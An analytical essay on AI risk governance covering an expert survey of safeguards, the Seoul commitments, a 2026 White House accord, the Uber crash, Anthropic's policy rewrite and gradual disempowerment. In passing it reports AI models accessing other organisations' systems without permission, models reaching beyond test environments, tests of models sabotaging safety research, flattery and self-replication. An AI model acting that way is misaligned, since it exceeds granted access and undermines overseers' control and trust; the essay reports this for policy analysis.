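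The survey's measures came from existing literature. Fifteen people at an AI safety conference were asked to rate an early list of 37 measures, and the final survey had 27. Participants rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of the four risks, then picked the ten measures they would combine. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey.

Uuk and colleagues singled out eight measures that did well in both parts:

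| Measure | Agreement that it would work, from lowest to highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| **Reporting incidents and sharing security information** | 70–91% |
| **Risk assessment before release** | 70–86% |
| **Whistleblower protection** | 66–75% |
| **Outside review of how a company tests its models** | 63–83% |
| **Independent model audits before release** | 62–87% |
| **Board risk committees, risk officers and internal audit** | 59–79% |
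| **Red lines set by a third party** | 51–78% |
| **Filtering of inputs and outputs** | 51–84% |

A majority of participants thought all eight measures would work against each of the four risks. Almost two-thirds included independent audits among their ten measures. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Checking customers' identities drew the most doubt, with 9% considering it technically infeasible.

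The red lines are stricter than the table's soft measures and most of what companies have promised in their own policies. They are limits on risk or capability that a regulator or standards body would set, and a company that crossed one would have to stop development and deployment immediately. This rule can apply to any risk, but someone still has to decide where the line is for each one.

Filtering has the widest range in the table, at 33 points, and whistleblower protection has the narrowest, at 9. This is roughly what one would expect, since an employee can report any kind of problem, while a filter has to recognise particular content. A viral genome is presumably much easier to recognise than a biased assessment of a job applicant.

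Comments from some participants suggest that measures meant for every risk may still favour sudden harms over diffuse ones. They thought safety drills would help with acute emergencies but found it hard to imagine a realistic drill for bias or the slow weakening of democracy. They also doubted that unlearning could deal with these harms, because the relevant knowledge is bound up with so much else in the model. A few worried that even independent audits might miss biases and slowly developing risks. But only 24 people commented on feasibility, so these may be minority views.

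### Agreement isn't the size of the effect

In the survey, Uuk and colleagues counted how many experts thought a measure would work, but did not ask how much it would reduce each risk or what it would cost. A measure that everyone expects to help slightly can therefore score higher than one that most people expect to help enormously. In the example with losses of 100, 10 and 10, well-informed experts would all agree that the general safeguard reduces every risk and the specific one reduces only one. The general safeguard would score higher, although it saves 24 and the specific one saves 60.

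The selection of measures also favoured general ones. Uuk and colleagues looked for measures that were neither too general nor too specific, so that they would apply in a variety of situations. They chose the top eight partly by agreement across all four risks, so a measure that eliminated the danger of biological weapons but did nothing about discrimination could not have made the list. Some participants said they would have preferred scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, because the categories were so broad that measures were difficult to judge.

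All 27 measures were also for AI model developers to carry out themselves, which leaves out competition policy and treaties. Participants came closest to structural remedies in their own suggestions, which included making companies liable for damage and taxing them to fund outside safety work. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experts on labour markets, so their survey can't show whether general safeguards would help with job losses. Saeri and colleagues' panel did expect mitigation to help with unemployment, but that survey left the measures mostly undefined.

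The sample is another reason for caution. About 12 of the 76 participants specialized in CBRN risks, but the ratings for those risks came from everyone. Only six participants worked in industry, where people might have a better idea of what goes wrong when a company tries to implement these measures.

More importantly, participants had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. This was a reasonable way to separate the merits of a measure from the quality of its enforcement. But the survey therefore supports mandatory audits under a competent regulator, and provides much less evidence about audits that a company arranges for itself.

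### When everyone has to agree

Negotiation can produce weak rules even if everyone knows which safeguards would work best. Suppose six companies are discussing a compulsory delay before releasing a dangerous model. The longest delays they would accept are 0, 10, 30, 60, 90 and 90 days. If all six have to agree, there will be no delay. Without the most reluctant company, the other five could agree on 10 days, and without the two most reluctant, the remaining four could agree on 30.

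The number of risks a framework covers doesn't affect this result. A longer agenda might even help, because it gives the parties something to trade. A company that dislikes outside audits might accept them if its rival accepts a security rule the rival has been resisting. So a framework that covers one risk and has many signatories could easily be weaker than one that covers many risks and has a single author.

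Companies can also make an agreement look stricter than it is. They can agree on a process, such as having a safety team or hiring an auditor, without agreeing on an outcome, such as keeping a model from giving useful help with nerve gas. Or they can agree on an outcome but let each signatory define it.

### Seoul: a strict rule with a blank in it

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes much further than audits and reports. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

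Such a varied group could accept a release condition because the commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. This makes their agreement less surprising, even if agreement among many parties produces only weak rules. The commitments name no particular severe risk and give no figure for what is intolerable. Companies were supposed to seek input from trusted outsiders, including their own governments "as appropriate", and explain how they had chosen their thresholds. In the example of the six companies, the equivalent would be a promise by each to wait for as long as it thought necessary.

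Some companies did specify their own safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes company policies with conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. The commitments, which contained no specific safeguards, were therefore compatible with quite specific policies, including thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies before the summit, though, so the commitments did not prompt all of them. The results were also uneven, as SaferAI's median score of 18% suggests.

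The blank also lets a company change its answer. The signatories said that their approaches might evolve and that they would publish their reasons. Anthropic did so when it replaced its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. But some of its current commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, and the Seoul condition doesn't mention competitors. The two are hard to reconcile unless signatories' freedom to change their approaches extends to the condition itself.

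At the same summit, 27 countries tried to go further by agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that helps people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A shared threshold would have set the same limit for every company. Europe's Code of Practice, finished the following year, still has each company set its own risk tiers.

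The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices. Most were general, such as testing by people who try to break the model, protection of model weights, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. One of the few specific measures was to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. This mainly guards against fraud and deception, so the text was more specific about a common harm than about any possible catastrophe.

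### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, takes almost the opposite approach. The companies named some risks but agreed to very little about results. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company is to have: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

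*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

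All five items are processes. A company could complete them on time even if its latest model was unsafe, since hiring an auditor doesn't commit it to following the auditor's recommendations. Companies are expected to fix the problems they find, but the accord has no rule about stopping development or release in the meantime.

| | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | 16 companies in May 2024 | 6 companies in September 2026 |
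| **Risks named** | None, only "severe risks" | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking |
| **Who sets the limits** | Each company, with outside input | Each company, through internal standards |
| **If safeguards fall short** | Don't develop or deploy the model | Fix the problem |
| **Outside scrutiny** | Outside test results "as appropriate" | Independent auditor or evaluator |

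One clause comes closer to requiring an outcome, saying that the companies are to make sure their models don't break into computer systems or use them in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording with incidents at three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. For biological and chemical threats, which hadn't caused comparable embarrassment, the accord calls for monitoring rather than a specific result. If the signatories set their priorities by past incidents, that is a poor method for tail risks, where the aim is to act before the first incident.

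The accord lists few risks, so a long list can't explain its weakness. It names no structural risks and leaves out discrimination and manipulation. Five of the six companies were original signatories of the Seoul commitments, which included a release condition but named no severe risks. For those five, the accord combines named risks with a weaker release rule, but also a firmer promise of outside scrutiny.

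Bargaining is a more plausible explanation, and some evidence supports it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so at least one party would apparently have accepted more. Even this text did not satisfy everyone, since Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories at Seoul, attended the White House event without signing (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

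But the text may have been weak before anyone bargained over it. The same article reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted it. According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he had begun thinking about it only the week before, at a state dinner. That left little time for hard negotiation. Trump had resisted new safety rules and said that companies should police themselves. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in early September that every binding review of AI proposed in Washington had become voluntary. An agreement that one company drafts for a president who doesn't want regulation could easily be this mild even without any compromise.

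The survey supports the accord less than it might seem to. Participants rated independent audits and board committees highly, but they assumed legal duties, a competent regulator, and auditors who test a model before release and judge whether it is safe. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are working as intended, so a weak control could pass if it works as designed.

### Audits and security as foundations

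Defenders of general safeguards can reply that specific ones depend on them. A filter for biological weapons requests depends on the company's security, because it runs on the developer's own computers and anyone who steals the model's weights can run a copy without it. Companies also need independent testers to find out whether the filter works, and incident reports to learn how people get round it. Participants in the survey by Uuk and colleagues compared incident reporting with reporting in aviation, and several wanted companies to report near misses as well as actual harm. If one developer describes a trick that almost defeated its filter, others can fix their filters before anyone tries the trick on them. However, one participant warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

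Suppose biological misuse has an expected loss of 100 and a filter would prevent 60% of it, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that attackers will get a stolen copy of the model without the filter. The filter then prevents a loss of only 45. Better security that halves the chance of theft to 1 in 8 raises this to 52.5. The earlier example treated each safeguard as independent, so it left out gains like this extra 7.5 and probably undervalues security.

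General safeguards also depend on specific ones. Without a filter, better security prevents no harm in this example, because attackers can ask the public version of the model for help. An auditor with no specific safeguard to test can examine little more than the company's paperwork. So the reply is a good argument for requiring general safeguards in addition to specific ones, but not for requiring general ones alone. It is also stronger for some general safeguards than for others, since poor security can make a filter useless, but a filter can work well even if the company's board never discusses it.

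Whether the White House accord becomes a basis for specific safeguards depends a lot on the timetables due on 31 December. If a company commits to a specific control by a specific date, such as a biological filter that must withstand a specified level of attack, its new auditor can test it, but if the timetable consists mostly of further reviews, the auditor can confirm little more than that the reviews took place.

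## How structural pressure raises the odds of accidents and misuse

Misuse, accidents and structural harm mostly need different safeguards, but they are worth studying together because they can cause one another. A company under pressure from rivals may test a model less, which makes accidents more likely, or release it before the filters work, which makes misuse more likely. A framework that treats accidents and misuse separately could miss the pressure that makes both more likely.

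### The Uber crash and the official investigation

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how competition can contribute to what looks like a technical failure. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned that braking off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

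Nine months after their article, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It supports only part of this account, because the commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it ignored her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed.

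The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber told investigators it had added because false alarms might cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Volvo, which built the car, had its own emergency braking system, but this was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave technical reasons for this: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The technical reasons don't rule out commercial pressure, since needless braking also makes a car look bad, but they make the motive less clear than it is in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account.

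The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This fits poorly with the structural perspective, which assumes that better behaviour by one person often changes little. But the investigators also described this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation, and they blamed Uber's safety culture for letting it happen. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked what they were doing, so another operator might well have looked at a phone too.

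The crash is therefore good evidence that a company's internal conditions can cause accidents, but weaker evidence that competition does. Uber later fixed several of the problems without waiting for its rivals, by putting a second operator back in each car, monitoring operators in real time and keeping Volvo's emergency braking on. Other problems were outside the company, and would have remained for the next developer to test cars in Arizona even if Uber had been more careful. The state had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and the federal government let developers choose whether to submit safety assessments.

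### Five developers in a race

A simple model shows how much one careful company can achieve. Suppose that five AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the five chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Now suppose that the developers start racing and cut back on testing, which doubles each one's chance to 2%. The joint chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one developer returns to its old standards while the other four keep racing, the joint chance is:

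1 − 0.99 × 0.98⁴ = 8.7%

If only one of the five developers slows down, it bears all the disadvantages of doing so but removes only about a fifth of the risk that the race added. All five would have to slow down to bring the risk back to 4.9%.

Independence is a strong assumption. AI developers use similar methods and train on much of the same data, so a flaw in one company's models may well exist in the others'. At the opposite extreme, a single event would trigger every failure, and any developer with a 2% chance would fail whenever another one did:

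| | Independent failures | Completely shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| **All five are careful** | 4.9% | 1% |
| **All five race** | 9.6% | 2% |
| **One returns to 1%** | 8.7% | 2% |

If all developers' systems share the same failures, a catastrophe is less likely in any given year than if the systems fail independently, but one developer's caution does not reduce the risk. The catastrophe might also be worse, because several systems would fail at once. Real failures are presumably somewhere between fully shared and fully independent.

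Misuse can work much like the shared case even if the models have nothing in common. If all five models could help a terrorist make a weapon, the terrorist would look for the one with the weakest safeguards. Four good filters then help little if the fifth developer released its model before its filter was ready.

The doubling in this model is invented, and the real effect of racing could be much smaller or larger. The model also treats the five developers as equally dangerous. If one of them accounted for most of the risk, its caution alone would greatly reduce the total, and a regulator could concentrate on that company.

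Governments can face the same pressure, and they have no regulator above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their faster systems. Under such pressure, an official can fully understand the risk of accidents and still accept it.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

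In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a general promise to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. That promise was still in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. In the policy, Anthropic also argues that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, according to Futurism.

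Anthropic previously committed to strong future safeguards, but GovAI points to a clause that let it weaken them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model's weights has become a recommendation for the whole industry.

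The argument in Anthropic's policy goes further than the racing model does. In the model, a complete pause by one of the five developers still helps a little, lowering the joint chance from 9.6% to 7.8%. A pause makes things worse only if it raises each remaining developer's chance by more than about a quarter, from 2% to over 2.5%. That could happen if the others had relied on the paused company's safety research, or if they raced harder to win its customers, but the policy gives no estimate of how large this effect would be.

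Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave a somewhat different justification in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, and he rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if everyone held back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary agreement might never include everyone. In the model, though, it could still do a lot of good. If four developers returned to 1% and the fifth kept racing, the joint chance would fall to 5.9%. But the fifth might use the time to pull ahead, and the other four might then abandon the agreement.

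Karnofsky also described how the old policy affected Anthropic's assessments of its own models. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to pause while its rivals continued. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. This is probably the best reason in the episode for analysing the causes of harm together. Competition can distort the measurement of a risk as well as increase the risk, so anyone who reads a company's capability tests without considering its commercial position may trust them too much.

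The policy also created some pressure towards safety. Karnofsky believes it led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons than it would otherwise have had. One company's rule can therefore reduce misuse during a race, at least when the goal is achievable and doesn't require the company to stop. He is much less hopeful about goals that seem out of reach, which he thinks would lead staff to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose.

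GovAI first reacted negatively to Anthropic's rewrite, then came to view it more favourably. Its researchers thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they had already doubted that it would ever pause. They accepted that the collective action problem was real, and argued that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation, since only rules that bind every developer would solve it.

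Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in future. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also feared that companies would use their rivals' behaviour to excuse almost any risk, in which case Anthropic's response to the race between AI companies will intensify that race.

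He also quoted defenders. The AI researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that this was no longer plausible. Sam Bowman of Anthropic agreed and said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop.

Competition influenced Anthropic's promises, as the company itself says. It is harder to tell whether competition has made an accident or an attack more likely, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and might have broken the old commitment anyway once it became hard to keep.

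### How small harms might add up

In the racing model, structural pressure makes a sudden disaster more likely. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. Her argument for accumulative risk has roughly three premises:

1. AI causes many harms that are serious but survivable, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption.
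2. These harms reinforce one another and weaken the institutions that would normally repair them.
3. A shock that a healthy society could survive then causes an irreversible collapse.

Few people would dispute that AI can cause survivable harms, but it is less certain whether those harms reinforce one another. In Chin's example, automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. But societies also repair themselves. People learn to distrust fake videos, governments pass laws, and AI can help find vaccines and fix insecure software. Kasirzadeh's defenders could reply that repair requires trust and a working government, both of which AI may be weakening. The answer depends on whether damage or repair is faster, and that could differ a lot between countries.

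Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a war, in the next decade. If the shock comes, a healthy society has a 1% chance of collapsing, and one weakened by diffuse harms has a 5% chance. The overall chance of collapse is 0.1% for the healthy society and 0.5% for the weakened one. Diffuse harms would account for four-fifths of the weakened society's risk, although an investigator would probably blame the pandemic or the war.

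Irreversibility is the hardest part to establish, because societies have recovered from terrible wars and plagues. The argument doesn't need it if the outcome only has to be a catastrophe. Chin uses that word for several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order, and a society could recover from either.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Krueger, describes how people could lose control without any shock. No AI system has to rebel, and nobody has to plan the result:

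1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part.
2. Competition leads organisations to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object.
4. Losses of influence in one area speed up losses in the others, until people cannot regain control.

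Institutions seem to serve people partly because they depend on them, though that is probably not the only reason. One objection is that governments already support many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But those societies still depend on most adults, so this may not tell us much about a society that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil.

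**AI replaces people.** The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that people would still find work even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and best used where AI's advantage is greatest. It doesn't imply that people could live on what they earned. If computing power kept getting cheaper, wages for work that AI could do might fall very low.

**People lose influence.** Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought people would probably keep their influence if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user wanted, because people could then ask their own systems how to protect their interests. But good advice to one person can still be bad for everyone. An AI system serving its user might correctly tell a factory owner to replace the staff because competitors are about to do the same, or tell one of the five developers that slowing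 down alone would achieve little.

In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complained that people often avoid the problem by assuming that another part of society will handle it. They expect the state to correct the economy and something else to constrain the state. This criticism is fair to make of anyone who hasn't thought about how the state would change, but it doesn't show that the state would fail. A government that taxed AI companies heavily and shared the money might preserve much of its citizens' independence.

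Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more convincing as a case for acting early than as a prediction that people will lose control for good. Workers won better laws during industrialisation, which suggests that societies can correct a harmful economic change while it is happening. But those workers had power because employers needed them and they could strike. The precedent is encouraging for the period in which people still have that power, and is little guide to what would happen afterwards.

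Neither argument includes a probability estimate, and both depend on several uncertain steps. But they undermine a strict division between diffuse harms and tail risks, because one could turn into the other. An entry test like OpenAI's, which admits only harms that are immediate or have no feasible remedy, might not admit gradual disempowerment until it was too late to prevent.

### One analysis, separate remedies

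These links are a good reason to analyse the causes of harm together, but they also make the causes harder to rank on one list. In the racing model with independent failures, the race accounts for 4.7 of the 9.6 percentage points of risk. A list that scored accidents at 9.6 and competition at 4.7 would count those 4.7 points twice. Saeri and colleagues' survey listed competitive dynamics beside weapons and misalignment, so some of its scores may overlap in this way. An analyst could avoid this by treating competition as a factor that changes the probability of other harms, and giving it a separate score only for the damage it does by itself.

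Linked causes can also be addressed with separate safeguards. If all five racing developers used a technical fix that halved each one's chance of causing a catastrophe, the joint chance would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%, the same as if they had stopped racing. Doing both would reduce it to 2.5%. Which to try first depends on the cost of each and on whether companies in a race would take the time to install the fix. Deciding that requires an understanding of both the engineering and the incentives, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to work on AI risk alongside technical experts.

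Even a remedy for a structural problem can be quite specific. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol as an example of countries cooperating to contain a technology's unintended effects. The protocol changed the incentives of many governments and companies at once by restricting particular chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

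## Whether attention to one kind of harm displaces the others

Even when harms share causes, the people who work on them may compete for headlines, staff and legislators' time. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price quoted them in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) and objected that such critics were pushing aside long-term risks in favour of immediate ones. He asked why people shouldn't care about both.

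The House of Lords, whose view was closer to *Nature*'s, thought fears of apocalypse were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the near-term security risks it identified were cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are mostly forms of misuse. A government could therefore focus on present harms and still neglect structural ones.

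Displacement could mean that someone who reads about extinction worries less about bias, that a government moves money from one problem to the other, or that a legislature regulates one instead of the other. People can worry about both problems at once, but money spent on one can't also be spent on the other, so evidence about concern doesn't settle whether funding is displaced.

### What alarming headlines do to concern

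The best evidence on people's concern about AI harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

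Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential-risk headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
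|---|---|---|
| **Capability (1 to 5)** | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood (1 to 10)** | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact (1 to 10)** | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the 0.18-point rise in capability was statistically significant. The 0.42-point fall in impact, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed the usual cutoff. The third experiment was larger and didn't reproduce that fall. Based on a calculation from the published p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the third result. If such headlines distract people at all, the effect is probably small.

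Participants could give every harm a 10, so these ratings didn't force them to choose between harms. Asking people to divide £100 among different risks would have been closer to a budget decision. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, not to years of news coverage, and ordinary participants don't set research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

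The experiments provide less evidence on whether attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophes. Participants thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whereas the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern. But the public's priorities don't show that worrying about jobs makes people worry less about extinction.

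Attention to one kind of harm might even help with the others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced sustained public pressure. Several of them work for organisations that want more of that pressure, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, someone who first worries about chatbots and teenagers may later support rules that also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes the general case, but accepts that distraction sometimes happens. The small rise in perceived capability in the first experiment fits this view.

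### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Climate researchers have studied a similar question for longer. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat reduces their concern about older ones. Studies of the 2008 recession seemed to support it, because doubts about climate change grew as economic worries increased.

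COVID-19 was a much harder test of whether one worry displaces another. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for their own families, fell by only 0.10 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Displacement was mostly absent, although Whitmarsh had found it in one of the recession studies.

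Attention to climate change did fall, however. Evensen and colleagues also collected almost 124 million British tweets, and the share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following six months. The share in each of those six months was lower than in any month of the previous year. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to have halved the climate share just by enlarging the total.

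*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) found that as COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them didn't. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) instead reported support for the original hypothesis that worry itself is limited, because climate tweets showed less fear and anger as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Tweets are a doubtful measure of worry, though, because the most anxious people may have switched to posting about the virus. According to *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, surveys tend to support a limit on attention more than a limit on worry.

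These findings don't settle whether other worries displace concern about climate change. Evensen and colleagues note that school strikes and Australian wildfires might have raised concern between their two surveys and so hidden a fall, though they doubt this. The comparison with AI is weaker still, since a pandemic that closes schools is much harder to ignore than a headline about a future catastrophe. But a limit on attention would matter a lot for institutions, because a minister can remain worried about discrimination and never find time to deal with it.

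### The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the science and technology department (DSIT), listed four areas for early tests: misuse, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The institute later hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

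In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling through other programmes. The institute would work on the risks of AI being used for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse, and would still cover risks "from the models themselves".

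In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said these had "always" been the team's priorities. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start, as Fortune (2025) reported. DSIT's 2023 plan had included discrimination, though Kyle and Hogarth may be right about where most of the effort went. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the closer relationship with defence and warned that using these models for national security creates its own dangers.

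Kyle's letter also says that the change matched public expectations. That is hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people saw bias, misinformation and job losses among AI's most pressing risks.

The institute's later work was broader than its new name suggests. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six areas of risk, which compare with the earlier documents as follows:

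| Subject | 2023 plan | February 2025 announcement | Later agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | Included | Included | Two areas |
| **Loss of control** | Included | Included | One area |
| **Fraud and other crime** | Mainly cybercrime | Included | One area |
| **Manipulation** | Included | Not mentioned | One area |
| **Jobs and overreliance** | No planned tests | Not mentioned | Part of a new area |
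| **Bias and discrimination** | Included | Excluded | No area |

The new area, "societal resilience", covers labour markets, overreliance on AI and instability caused by many AI agents interacting. When UK AISI introduced the team, it mentioned both chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and schools that were struggling with AI tools. In spring 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether models would sabotage safety research and, a day later, a paper on why models flatter users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers both kinds of risk, recording a rise in success on self-replication tests from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 and describing growing use of AI to research political issues.

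So the institute still covers some diffuse harms, having kept fraud and taken on the labour market, but it lost discrimination. That looks more like a political decision about which subjects belong in a security agency than a general shift towards tail risks.

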